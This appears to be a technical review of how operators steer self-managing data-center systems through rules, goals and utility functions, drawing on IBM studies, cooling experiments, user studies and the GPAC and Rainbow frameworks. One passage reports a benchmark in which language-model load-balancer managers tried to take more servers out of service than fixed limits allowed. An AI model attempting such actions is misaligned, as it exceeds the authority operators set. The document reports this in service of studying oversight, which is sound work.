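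To test the policy, the researchers replayed four days of 1995 traffic from a NASA website at ten times the original speed. The load never exceeded 55 clients, so the last rule never applied. Average response time met the target in 574 of 576 one-minute intervals, and the estimated energy saving was 20% on weekdays and 42% at weekends. These savings are estimates because the researchers only simulated the shutdowns. A real server took five to ten minutes to restart, which in the sped-up replay would have covered up to 100 minutes of the original traffic.

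Das and colleagues acknowledged that measuring every decision at every level of demand is feasible only for small systems. Their table had one column for demand and one for the number of servers. A table with a dozen columns would be much harder to calculate, and an operator might not learn much from it.

### Forecasts and spare servers

A server that takes minutes to start has to be switched on before customers need it. In the nine-server version of this system, Kephart wanted the manager to predict demand five to ten minutes ahead, using forecasts that "err on the side of caution" without being overly conservative.

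The dollar example with three servers shows how caution about a possible rise in demand changes the allocation. Giving trading a second server early in the morning costs $52 an hour if demand never rises. Leaving it with one costs $248 an hour if demand climbs to its late-morning level. A manager that maximizes expected utility should therefore give trading the second server once the chance of a rise exceeds 52/(52 + 248), or about 17%. An operator who looked at the current demand and the utility function would predict that trading has one server, but on many mornings it would have two.

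The designers' additions, such as the nine-server manager's spare servers and limits on switching, can widen this gap. In the four-server prototype, the power controller could ignore or cancel commands that arrived too close together. The same demand could therefore produce different numbers of running servers, depending on what had happened a few minutes before. An operator who checked the manager's choice against the utility function might conclude that the manager was malfunctioning.

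These additions are sensible because the function scores each moment separately and has no term for the minutes a server spends starting up. Hanson, Kephart and colleagues (2012) gave another reason to limit switching in an IBM patent, *Systems and methods for coordinated management of power usage and runtime performance*: servers tend to fail sooner if they are turned on and off more often. An operator could include that wear in the utility function. If the designers use a fixed rule instead, they save the operator some work but make the trade-off on the operator's behalf.

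Forecasting has become more elaborate since then. According to *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026), Google's Autopilot combines statistics of recent use with machine-learned recommendations to set processor limits, memory limits and the number of copies for the company's computing jobs. More accurate forecasts should help, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, found that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy actually saved.

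### How the manager searches for the best setting

Two managers with the same utility function, model and forecast can still behave differently if they search for the best setting in different ways. Steinder, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Coordinated management of power usage and runtime performance*, built a system that moved applications onto as few servers as could be justified and switched off the rest. Three utility functions gave markedly different results, with power savings of up to 65% without breaking a service contract. The study does not show that an operator could have predicted these savings before running the system.

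Steinder and colleagues wrote that a few "easily-understood parameters" controlled the trade-off between power and performance. Hanson and colleagues, the same four researchers, described the parameters in the patent. Performance is the fraction by which an application beats its response-time target, so it is 0 at the target and would be 1 if responses were instant. One parameter sets the desired performance, which an operator can put slightly above 0 as a safety margin against errors in the model. Another, called rigidity, determines how strictly the manager holds to that level when it could save power by falling short.

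Both parameters are easy to explain, but the manager did not simply maximize the function they defined. Hanson and colleagues reported earlier findings that adding up the values of all applications favoured the important ones too much and often starved the rest of resources. They wrote that the resulting behaviour "can be hard to predict and analyze", and administrators tended to expect all applications to do about equally well. The designers therefore had one controller divide processor time to raise the lowest performance of any application, and another use the utility function only to choose which servers to run. They accepted a somewhat lower total utility in return for fairness.

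The second controller also compared only some of the possible sets of servers. It started with the servers already running, tried adding or removing one at a time, and stopped when a change no longer raised utility. It could also limit how many servers differed from the current set, partly to prevent oscillation.

Nobody tried this search on the function that Das and colleagues used, but a calculation shows what could happen. It keeps the invented figure of 200 watts per server and assumes that one or two servers would be far too slow to earn anything:

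| Servers on | Value of response time | Cost of the extra servers' power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 2 | 0 | 240 | −240 |
| 3 | 378 | 480 | −102 |

A manager that compares all three options switches to one server. A manager that starts with three servers and removes one at a time finds that two would be worse, so it keeps all three. Customers then get answers in 1.05 seconds, far sooner than they would with one server. The operator may well prefer that outcome, but it results from a shortcut in the search and scores lower on the utility function.

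### Value curves learned from experience

An application manager can also learn what servers are worth without a model of how they work. Tesauro and colleagues compared learning with using a model in the prototype data center, with five servers, a trading site and a batch job.

The model, taken from queueing theory, treated each server as a separate queue. The manager calculated from the measured response time how many requests a server could handle per second, then used that rate to predict response times with more or fewer servers. It averaged each new rate with its previous estimate to limit the effect of any one odd measurement.

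The averaging can determine whether a server moves. Suppose two servers share 60 requests a second equally and respond in 50 milliseconds, which implies a service rate of 1/0.05 + 30 = 50 requests a second each. A pause in the software then raises the response time to 200 milliseconds, and the apparent service rate drops to 35. Without averaging, the manager predicts that responses will keep taking 200 milliseconds. With averaging, it uses the mean of the two rates, 42.5, and predicts a response time of 1/(42.5 − 30) seconds, or 80 milliseconds. If the utility function drops steeply at 100 milliseconds, only the manager without averaging predicts a large gain from requesting a third server.

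The alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its estimates according to the rewards that follow. The manager kept a table of 650 cells, one for each combination of 130 demand levels and five possible numbers of servers. Each cell held an estimate of what that number of servers was worth at that demand. After every allocation, the manager updated the relevant cell using the utility it had just obtained plus half the estimated value of the next situation, a fraction chosen by the designers. The queueing version looked only one period ahead, so the two managers optimized slightly different objectives although the operator had stated only one.

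Both methods achieved nearly the same average utility, close to the calculated maximum. They did much better than random allocation or the best fixed division, which was three servers for trading and two for the batch job. Adding a second trading site gave a similar result. An operator who cares only about total utility might reasonably not mind which method the manager uses, but similar averages do not mean the managers made the same decisions at the same times.

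The learning method was also unpredictable by design, because it made one allocation in ten at random to give the manager experience with choices it would otherwise avoid. Tesauro and colleagues found that this reduced utility very little, though according to the notes to Kephart's 2011 talk, performance was poor during a long training period. Later work by Tesauro's group let the program learn offline before it took control, as *ARGOS* (2026) recounts in its history of learned controllers. A review, *Machine learning-based cloud resource allocation algorithms* (2025), still warned that performance can temporarily worsen while such systems explore.

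If the operator changes the utility function, the queueing model remains valid and the new values take effect at once. Tesauro and colleagues noted that the learned table, however, might have to be retrained from scratch, because each cell combines a prediction about the system with the value placed on the result. Until it was retrained, the manager would still act partly on the old values. But a queueing model can gradually become inaccurate as users change their habits, while a manager that keeps learning may be able to adapt.

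### Two managers and one processor

So far, one manager has had the machines to itself. Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, combined IBM's WebSphere, which managed performance, with a separate manager that held a server below a power limit by slowing its processor. In one test they kept the number of clients constant and set the limit at 100 watts. They expected the system to settle down. Instead, processor speed and the number of requests in progress rose and fell for the whole run of nearly three hours:

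1. The power manager slowed the processor to stay within the limit.
2. WebSphere continued to assume the full speed of 3,000 megahertz, so it overestimated how much processing each request needed.
3. It therefore let fewer requests run at once.
4. With less work to do, the processor used less power, and the power manager raised its speed.
5. WebSphere's estimates fell, it let in more requests, and the cycle began again.

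Sending WebSphere the actual processor speed ended the oscillation. Kephart and colleagues wrote that they had discovered the need for this "inadvertently". The system's designers did not foresee the problem, so an operator could hardly have foreseen it by reading the utility function.

Uncoordinated managers were common at the time. *No “Power” Struggles*, by Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues at HP Labs, observed that researchers had developed power-saving methods for hardware and software, and for single machines and whole data centers, without working on how to coordinate them. *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance*, by Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009), warned that this lack of coordination could be unsafe as well as inefficient. It added that the managers often cannot be designed together, for instance when an application runs on a cloud platform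 whose workings its developers cannot see.

Once the two managers were sharing information, the IBM system followed its utility function fairly well. The function assigned a value of 1 when responses met the one-second target, reduced that value in proportion to any delay beyond it, and subtracted a fixed amount for each watt used. Once responses were late, saving a watt justified 10 milliseconds of extra delay if that amount was 0.01, and 50 milliseconds if it was 0.05.

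| Power policy | Price per watt | Average power | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power management | – | 104.9 W | – |
| Calculated from measurements | 0.01 | 95.3 W | 9.2% |
| Learned | 0.01 | 96.1 W | 8.4% |
| Learned | 0.05 | 92.7 W | 11.6% |

The two policies with the same price behaved much alike, although one came from a table of measurements and the other from reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of model does not always matter much. Multiplying the price by five reduced average power by only another 3.4 watts, while response times were 20–30% worse. The processor rarely drew much less than 80 watts at any setting, so there was little left to save. An operator would need to know this to guess the effect of a higher price.

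With three clients or fewer, the calculated policy set the power limit at 120 watts, the highest available, when one would expect about 85. The limit made almost no difference at such low demand, so tiny measurement errors determined which setting appeared best. The rule was harmless, though it might worry someone reading the policy.

Measuring response time and power for that policy took about a week and covered 110 combinations of power limit and demand. If a second server had its own limit, there would be 1,100 combinations, which would take ten weeks to measure at the same rate. The learned policies needed only 12 hours of data. They could also be drawn as a simple curve relating the power limit to the number of clients, so a learned policy can still be readable.

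### Fan speeds and air ducts

The cooling example from Kephart's talk shows how a smooth change in a utility function can produce a sudden change in behaviour. The underlying experiments, reported in *Utility-function-driven energy-efficient cooling in data centers* (2010), took place in a real data center with two air-conditioning units. The researchers measured how fan speeds affected energy use and temperature, then calculated the best speeds for different temperature limits. Kephart summarized the results as three rules:

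| Temperature limit | Fan 1 | Fan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 76°F | 60% | 60% |
| 76°F to 84°F | off | above 60% |
| Above 84°F | off | 60% |

When the operator allows the room to get warmer, fan 1 stops altogether at 76°F and fan 2 speeds up, then slows down again above 84°F. The operator would probably have expected both fans to slow down gradually. The power figures in Kephart's notes suggest why they don't. A fan uses about 1.5 kilowatts at 60% speed and about 6.3 at full speed. Since a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, one fan can run at about three-quarters speed before it uses more power than two at 60%. Once one fan can keep the room cool enough at that speed, switching the other off saves power.

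The best fan settings also seem to depend on the steepness of the temperature step. For a limit of 80.6°F, the setting in the table has fan 1 off, but in another of Kephart's calculations, with a much steeper step, the best setting for the same limit was both fans at 60%.

Then the researchers fitted air ducts, which they called snorkels, to the bottom half of the server racks. The best setting changed from both fans at 60% to one fan at 60% and the other off, and the energy saving rose from 12% to 14%. The utility function stayed the same, but the change in airflow meant that one air conditioner should now be off.

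With new measurements, the manager can recalculate the rules, and an operator can see the change before it takes effect. If someone later removed the ducts and nobody repeated the measurements, the manager would leave one unit off while the racks overheated. But a handwritten fan rule would become outdated in the same way, and its author would have to work out a replacement from scratch.

In *A Unified Approach to Coordinated Energy-Management in Data Centers*, Das, Yarlanki and colleagues tried the method on a commercial data center with ten air-conditioning units and 186 racks. They used a simplified model of air flow to estimate the temperature around each unit, and considered all 386 ways of turning off up to four of them. The best combination had nine units on and saved 10.3 kilowatts. But the hottest air returning to a unit would have been 88.9°F, above the utility function's limit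 of 80.6°F.

The utility function in the earlier cooling calculation multiplied the energy saving by a soft temperature score, so it could score a setting higher even if it left the room too hot. An operator who had entered 80.6°F would not expect 88.9°F. However, the calculation also produced the predicted temperature, so the operator could reject the setting before using it.

The temperature also depended on where in the room the computing work ran. Spreading the work evenly over the cooled zones would have saved the same 10.3 kilowatts and cut the largest rise in air temperature from 24.9°F to 19.1°F. A separate manager that moved jobs between racks could therefore cancel the benefit of well-chosen cooling settings or make up for poorly chosen ones.

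### Previews and limits for learned managers

Learned controllers now run some cooling systems outside the laboratory. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that one reduced energy use by 14–21% in a production data center, but it lists the difficulty of interpreting such controllers as an obstacle. It recommends classical optimization instead, because the calculation is transparent and gives the same answer every time. That would make an unexpected action easier to trace but not necessarily easier to predict, since the fan speeds in Kephart's table also came from an ordinary optimization.

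*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts, without survey data, that operators would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimizer. It calls for cautious estimates of what would have happened under different settings. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling controllers, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the controller makes decisions from live sensor data, and the system records them without carrying them out. Operators can then compare these decisions with those of the existing controls. They would learn a lot about ordinary days, but much less about an emergency that did not happen during the trial. A shadow trial also cannot fully reveal an oscillation like the one between WebSphere and the power manager, because the controller never acts on the system.

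A hard limit works even when nobody has foreseen the situation. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested language models as managers of a load balancer, the software that distributes requests among servers. Fixed limits prevented a model from taking more than one server out of service per cycle or changing a server's share of the traffic too sharply. The models triggered these limits in 1.63% of decisions overall. The smallest Qwen3.5 model triggered them in 5.2% of its decisions, while the models with perfect results never did. In 62 decisions, a model tried to take two or three servers out of service at once. An operator could not have predicted these attempts from the instructions, but could be sure that none would succeed.

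Enforcing limits directly can also work better than putting penalties in the function that a controller maximizes. The review of data-center energy describes a cooling controller that checked and corrected each action before carrying it out. This led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did, and the system still saved substantial power.

Whether an operator can guarantee a limit depends on what the limit restricts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in live cooling experiments in two commercial buildings, the controller could guarantee limits on its own actions but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within bounds. In the two-fan data center, an operator could therefore rule out switching off both fans, but keeping every rack below 80.6°F would still depend on the temperature model.

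When a controller is too complex to display as a table, explaining only the dangerous cases may be enough. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes REGUARD, a program that looks for states in which a learned controller performs badly and works out what adjustment would have helped. It then writes threshold rules that apply the adjustment whenever similar conditions return. The thresholds come from the controller's normal operation, for example a reading higher than 95% of those seen on ordinary traffic. An operator can read these rules and disagree with them, as with any action policy, but they give no protection in bad states that the search missed.

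## Experiments in which people managed systems through policies

Two experiments at IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose tested how well people could run a system through policies compared with manual control. The account below is based on the abstracts of the two papers, which give neither the number of participants nor the exact measures.

### A simulated city

*Policity* (Campbell, Kandogan and colleagues, 2005) examined the benefits and drawbacks of policy-based administration. Participants managed a simulated city either by stating policies or by doing the work by hand in a graphical interface. Novices performed 50% better with policies, but the policy interface had a significantly higher "interaction workload".

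The abstract does not define that term, which presumably means how much work participants had to do at the interface. If so, the result is awkward for IBM, which had promoted self-managing systems as an answer to a shortage of staff. The setting may explain part of the result, since people in an experiment have to write all their policies and then have little time to benefit from them, whereas an operator might write a policy once and rely on it for months.

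The 50% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the score measured. It applies only to novices, and people who already managed the city well by hand may have gained less.

### A simulated online shop

Kandogan, Campbell and colleagues (2006), in *Policy-based Management of an E-commerce Business Simulation*, examined experience more directly. Their participants managed a simulated e-commerce website by hand and through policies, and the researchers judged the results by both business and technical measures. They also investigated how detailed the representation of a policy should be. They found that:

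- policies produced better results overall;
- people performed significantly better with policies after gaining experience of manual control;
- people performed marginally worse by hand after using policies;
- highly detailed policy representations marginally improved the technical results but made no significant difference to the business results.

"Marginally" usually means that a difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the last two findings are weaker than the others.

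Manual practice probably helped because it taught people how the website responded to their actions. People probably didn't just get better with time on either interface, because their manual performance was slightly worse after a session with policies.

The finding on detail is less useful to an operator because the abstract does not explain whether a more detailed representation had more conditions, more exact numbers or something else. Extra detail might also have helped the business too little for the experiment to detect.

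### The out-of-the-loop problem

Kandogan and colleagues suggested that manual performance worsened because of the "classic out-of-the-loop problem". Once software takes over reading the measurements, choosing actions and carrying them out, the operator mostly watches, and may be slow to notice a fault and poorly prepared to take control.

Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had already warned in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004) that autonomic computing could have this effect. They listed three reasons why automation can leave operators less aware of what a system is doing. Operators who trust a system stop checking it carefully. Operators who only watch a system are worse at detecting problems and stepping in than those who are actively involved. And designers often hide details that they believe operators no longer need. As a result, operators have less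 routine work but more to do in a crisis, when they must quickly make sense of a complex system in an unexpected state.

Suppose the manager of the three servers has divided them well for six months. Then a faulty sensor reports that the trading site has almost no visitors, and the manager gives two servers to the batch job in the late morning, when the site needs two. An operator who used to move servers by hand would probably remember that need, but one who has only ever specified a utility function has to work it out while customers wait.

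The online shop experiment is limited evidence of this danger because it did not show experienced administrators losing a skill. The people who started with policies had not yet managed the simulated shop by hand, so they may just have learned less about it. Learning less could be the more serious problem for a company that has used policies for years, though, because its new operators would never get the manual practice that made policies more effective in the experiment.

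Barrett and colleagues did not want operators to watch the system constantly, because that would defeat the purpose of automating it. They recommended displays that give operators an adequate picture of normal operation and let them examine any component closely when something goes wrong. Like Kephart and Chess, they wanted new automation to begin by making recommendations. IBM's Tivoli similarly waited for a person to approve a third server. However, approving recommendations differs from managing by hand, and an operator who approves everything may learn very little.

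### What a comparison with manual control leaves out

Neither Almaden experiment can show whether operators do better with rules, goals or utility functions, and the abstracts do not identify which kind of policy the participants used. The benefit may also have had little to do with how people expressed their policies. Software can monitor every part of a city or a shop at once, so even a crude rule might do better than a novice who can attend to only one problem at a time.

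Real policies can also be vaguer than anything a simulation could carry out. In *Policy-based IT Automation*, Kandogan, Bailey and colleagues (2008) observed a storage architect whose policy was to give each customer the service they would get if they had the whole storage system to themselves. The policy did not specify how much performance this required. When a customer's request and an automatically updated database gave different names for the same machine, the architect used the customer's, because an identification number in the request matched and he knew the database sometimes picked up the wrong kind of name. The researchers concluded that people often deliberately write policies that depend on this sort of judgment. Experiments in which software executes every policy do not include it.

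A search of research on autonomic and self-adaptive systems, and of work on network intents since 2025, found no experiment that presented the same people with more than one of the three kinds of policy (rules, goals and utility functions). The search did not cover autoscaling, so such an experiment may exist in that field.

Researchers in these fields often evaluate the software instead. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025), for example, reports how accurately a system called Xumi turns network operators' requests into rules about which traffic routers let through. Experiments can also be hard to run. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) proposes a method by which people with conflicting interests can agree on a utility function, but describes the method as difficult to study under controlled conditions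 because it depends on the context. The paper instead outlines case studies, beginning with a team that plans robot missions. These would measure how long people take to agree and how satisfied they are with the function, but not whether they would have done better with rules.

Experiments on smart homes, unmanned vehicles and dishonesty come closer to comparing ways of giving instructions, although each participant used only one.

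### Rules and goals in a smart home

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) compared rules with "properties", their term for statements about what should always or never be true of a home. A property such as "the window should never be open while it is raining" separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, so it is a goal policy. Their program, AutoTap, turns properties into event-condition-action rules.

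The researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned each of them to an interface for writing rules or one for writing properties. After a short tutorial, each person attempted seven tasks drawn at random from a set of 14. Two researchers independently judged whether each answer was correct. Seventy-eight people gave usable answers.

In one task, a robot vacuum keeps getting stuck on the curtain drawstring, which lies on the floor when the curtains are open. People could solve this with a single property stating that the vacuum should never be on while the curtains are open. With rules, they needed two, one for the vacuum starting while the curtains are open and one for the curtains opening while the vacuum is running. Fewer than 5% of the people who used rules wrote both, while more than 55% of those who used properties solved the task.

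On each of the 14 tasks, a larger share of people answered correctly with properties than with rules. The difference was statistically significant on five tasks, which generally needed several rules. When one rule was enough, as in keeping a room from getting too hot, people often did about equally well with either interface. Similarly, the two server rules were each simple but failed when used together.

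People still made some mistakes when they used properties. Several people given the vacuum task stated that an open curtain and a running vacuum should "always occur together", which would start the vacuum whenever someone opened the curtains. One task required two properties or six rules, and every participant missed something. People rated the rule interface slightly more usable than the property interface (70.4 against 63.2), although the difference was not quite significant.

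Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks probably favoured properties. They had based the tasks on an earlier survey, in which 71 owners of smart devices listed things that should always or never be true in their homes. If the owners had instead listed what their homes should do when something happens, the tasks might have suited rules better.

The experiment also tested only whether people could state what they wanted, not whether they could predict what the home would do. A property can be satisfied in more than one way. AutoTap could satisfy the vacuum property by closing the curtains or by stopping the vacuum, and someone sitting by the window may well prefer one to the other. From the participants' correct answers, AutoTap produced an average of about two alternative sets of rules for each task. Its designers suggested that users could choose among them or let the program pick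 one at random. If properties contradicted one another, AutoTap reported that no rules could satisfy them all. Such a warning would help an operator in the afternoon, when no division of the three servers meets the goal.

### Adjustable priorities for unmanned vehicles

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which people worked with a utility function. Thirty participants each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner scored possible schedules with an objective function (another name for a utility function) and proposed the best it found. The participant could accept, reject or modify the proposal.

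One group of participants worked with a fixed function. Another could choose one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more area or saving fuel. A third could select any combination of the five. Selected priorities had a weight of 1, and most unselected ones kept a weight of 0.05. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, and in one the instructions changed every five minutes.

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but each had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. They were also better than the fixed-function group at reclassifying targets when new information arrived, which suggests that setting priorities kept them more involved and might reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

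People limited to one priority found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main instruction. But they changed the function about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine priorities. Three of them also destroyed a target when the instructions forbade it, which no one in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues thought the extra adjustments had probably made errors more likely.

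Being able to change the weights did not make the planner transparent to everyone. One participant who could combine priorities complained that "a lot is hidden from me in the decision making" and described having to trick the planner into doing things, even though this person could compare the proposed schedule with the current one and see how including a different task would change the plan. The complaint supports the criticism that utility functions hide what a system will do, but it came from one person, and participants had only about 45 minutes to learn the system. No group used rules, so it is unclear whether rules would have drawn fewer complaints.

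An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, reviewed by Clare and colleagues, shows why performance scores can mislead. Six people planned missions for unmanned aircraft and were told to favour valuable targets and short missions. The plans that scored best on those two criteria came from an interface that did not let people change the weights, but participants preferred the interface that gave them the most control. Interviews showed that they had also considered risk and other factors, so a plan that scored worse may have matched their own values better.

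### What people request through a dial

The form of an instruction can also affect what people are willing to request. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls that only they could see. They earned one cent per point reported, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

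In the first experiment, with 597 people, the researchers randomly assigned the method. In the second, 801 people took part, and those with access to a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did. The share who were honest was nearly the same in both experiments:

| How people reported the rolls | Closest kind of policy | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | none | about 95% |
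| Specified what the machine should report for each roll | action policy | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | none | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | utility function | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues called the dial "goal-based", but it trades one aim against another, as a utility function does. They attributed the results to people's moral reluctance to lie. To cheat by writing rules, someone has to enter a six next to a roll of one, while someone using the dial can turn it towards profit and leave the false reports to the machine.

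This concern differs from predictability, since people who turned the dial to profit may have known what would happen. It suggests that writing a rule can make people consider an action before they request it. Nobody had to write "take the trading site offline when it is busiest" for Unity's arbiter to do so, and an operator who had to write that rule would probably have reconsidered.

The percentages come from a task in which people could earn money by lying about dice rolls, so they are weak evidence about how operators run data centers. But an operator might face a similar temptation if slowing down the customers who pay least would raise profits. Assigning a low value to those customers' response times may well feel more acceptable than writing a rule that makes them wait.

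## Combining rules, goals and utility functions in one manager

An operator can use more than one kind of policy in the same manager. A rule can determine when the manager acts or which actions it may take, a goal can set limits, and the manager can use a utility function to choose among the remaining options. For example, an operator who never wants the manager to take the trading site offline could leave that action off the list and still let the manager optimize the rest.

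### GPAC: a utility function in place of a command

Radu Calinescu's General-Purpose Autonomic Computing framework (GPAC) is a manager that can work with many kinds of computing resource and accepts several kinds of policy. Calinescu (2009), in *General-Purpose Autonomic Computing Framework User Guide*, divided every policy into three parts:

- the scope, which selects the resources the policy covers;
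- the trigger, a condition that must hold before the manager acts;
- the action.

One example policy stops any process named "myApp2" after 5 p.m., or earlier if it has used more than 5,000 units of processor time. A utility policy has the same kind of scope and trigger, but its action is to maximize an expression. The operator supplies the expression, the settings the manager may change, the constraints on the result, and a reference to a model. The manager then chooses values for the settings. Version 0.13 did not accept goal policies directly, but operators could write them as two-valued utility functions.

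Calinescu also wrote all three kinds of policy for the same task, dividing a pool of servers among services. Service *i* has a priority pᵢ and needs at least wᵢ servers to meet its contract. The action policy gives each service a few spares in case servers fail:

```
nᵢ = ⌈α × wᵢ⌉,   with α between 1 and 2
```

The goal policy requires a service to have this full number before any service with a lower priority gets a server. It allows a service to have none only if services of equal or higher priority are using the whole pool. The utility policy is:

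```
maximize  Σᵢ pᵢ × u(wᵢ, nᵢ)  −  ε × Σᵢ nᵢ
```

Here u rises linearly from 0 at (2 − α)wᵢ servers to 1 at αwᵢ, and ε is a tiny penalty that discourages the use of unneeded servers. An allocation that uses more servers than exist has a utility of −∞.

Suppose a premium service has priority 2, a standard service has priority 1, each needs four servers, and α is 1.25. Three servers are then worth 0 to a service, four are worth 0.5 and five are worth 1, before multiplying by its priority. These figures are invented, but the results follow from Calinescu's formulas:

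| Working servers | Action policy | Goal policy accepts | Utility policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 premium, 5 standard | 5 premium and 1 to 5 standard, or 10 premium | 5 premium, 5 standard |
| 8 | 5 premium, 5 standard (impossible) | 5 premium and 1 to 3 standard, or 8 premium | 5 premium, 0 standard, 3 idle |

Calinescu acknowledged that the action policy optimistically assumes there are always enough servers. With eight, the utility policy finds an allocation the system can carry out, but it is a strange one that gives five servers to the premium service and none to the standard service. Four servers each would let both services meet their contracts but would score only 1.5, because neither would have a spare. Five premium servers score 2 on their own, and the other three would be worth nothing to the standard service, so the manager leaves them idle to save their tiny cost. Calinescu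 presented u as a simple sample, and an operator could prevent this outcome by adding a constraint that each service must have at least four servers.

Calinescu, in *General-Purpose Autonomic Computing*, tested a similar minimum on a simulated server where two services shared a processor. Each service had to receive at least 15% of the processor. The premium service had priority 100 and the standard service 10. Each service's utility was highest when responses took a second or less and fell to zero at two seconds. When premium demand left too little capacity for the standard service to answer within two seconds, the manager cut the standard service to exactly 15%. It raised the share again once premium demand fell. An operator could count on the 15%, but needed the model to predict any larger share. The model was a table of 920 combinations of demand and processor share, which Calinescu had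 built from 100 simulation runs.

He also tried a goal policy that needed no such table. Its goal was to keep each service using 55% to 80% of its processor share, and it changed a share by at most five percentage points at a time. This made the policy easier to set up but slower to respond to large changes in demand. During shortages it gave the standard service all the remaining capacity, which Calinescu considered a waste. It is a waste only if answers that take more than two seconds have no value, and a customer might still find a three-second answer useful.

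GPAC can log which resources the manager examined, which were within a policy's scope, whether the trigger held and which settings the manager changed, so that operators can trace an action. Operators can change the level of detail while the system is running. The log contains nearly everything they need for an action policy, but for a utility policy it omits the options the manager rejected and their predicted scores. In the eight-server case, the operator would see that the standard service had lost its servers, but not that an equal division had scored second. They could work that out by repeating the calculation from the model, whereas Polus, IBM's storage manager, logged the alternatives itself.

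Corrections also carry a small risk. When an operator loads a new description of the system's resources, GPAC deletes the policies in force, even if the new description differs only slightly from the old one. An operator who forgets to reload the policies leaves the system unmanaged.

### Hard limits around an optimizer

A hard limit removes some options but does not change how the manager ranks the rest, so the manager can choose an option that respects the limit but defeats its purpose. In the illustrative figures for Unity's peak demand, each server given to trading lowered total utility by 100. If the operator requires at least one trading server, the manager assigns exactly one. The batch job loses a server, and the trading site is online but far too slow to meet demand.

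A limit on response time would work better. If the operator requires an average of 50 milliseconds or less, only an allocation of three trading servers meets the limit, and customers get answers in 38 milliseconds. But if demand rises until three servers average 60 milliseconds, the manager has no permitted option.

One way to avoid this is to make some requirements hard and let the manager sacrifice others. Calinescu did so for a simulated data center with several clusters, or groups of servers. A cluster's availability is the fraction of a year during which it has enough usable servers. The utility function rewarded the manager for each cluster that reached its availability target:

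```
utility = Σᵢ priorityᵢ × GOAL(availabilityᵢ ≥ targetᵢ)  −  ε × Σᵢ serversᵢ
```

GOAL is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The hard limits were the total number of servers and the minimum that each cluster required. The manager could give up some targets if it could not reach them all, but it could not take a cluster below its minimum.

The word "priority" could still mislead an operator. Suppose three clusters have priorities of 3, 2 and 2, and the spare servers are enough to reach either the first cluster's target or both of the others. The manager chooses the other two because their priorities add up to 4. To put the first cluster's target ahead of both, the operator has to give that cluster a priority above 4.

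Hard limits can also conflict. If each of two services must have at least four servers and only seven are working, every allocation breaks a limit. If the policy gives a utility of −∞ to any allocation that breaks a limit, all the options tie, as every fan speed tied at zero in the cooling example. GPAC's MAXIMISE action combines all its limits in a single true-or-false expression, so the operator cannot mark one as more important than another.

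The trigger offers a partial solution. The operator could write one utility policy for when at least eight servers are working, with a minimum of four for each service, and another for when fewer are working, with a minimum only for the premium service. They would then know in advance which minimum the manager would drop. But they would have to write and check a policy for each level of shortage, work that utility functions were supposed to save.

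### Rainbow: choosing among strategies that people wrote

Rainbow, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University, restricts the optimizer more tightly. People write the possible repairs in a language called Stitch, and the manager uses a utility function only to choose among them. Garlan (2017) described each repair strategy as a decision tree of actions, called tactics. The branches have conditions, estimated probabilities and delays that give a tactic time to take effect.

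Suppose that in the afternoon the trading site has two servers and is too slow. The operator has written two strategies. One immediately takes the batch job's only server. The other first removes charts from the site's pages, and looks like this in simplified notation:

```
if trading is slow: simplify pages, then wait 60 seconds
    if trading is fast (70%): stop
    if trading is still slow (30%): take the batch job's server
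```

To compare the strategies, the manager needs a prediction of how well each outcome would serve the qualities that the operator cares about. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1:

| Outcome | Speed | Page content | Batch work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying is enough (70%) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Simplifying is not enough (30%) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average for "simplify first" | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
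| "Take the server" | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

If the operator gives speed a weight of 0.5, page content 0.2 and batch work 0.3, the totals are:

```
simplify first:   0.5 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.74
take the server:  0.5 × 0.9  + 0.2 × 1   + 0.3 × 0   = 0.65
```

The manager simplifies the pages. After 60 seconds it measures the response time and takes the server only if the site is still slow. If the operator had swapped the weights of page content and batch work, "take the server" would have won by 0.75 to 0.72.

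Even with the original weights, the manager would take the server at once if simplifying worked less than 25% of the time. Ghahremani, Giese and Vogel noted in *Efficient Utility-Driven Self-Healing Employing Adaptation Rules for Large Dynamic Architectures* (2018) that Rainbow ranks its repairs by how often they have succeeded. A run of failures could therefore change the manager's behaviour without anyone editing a policy.

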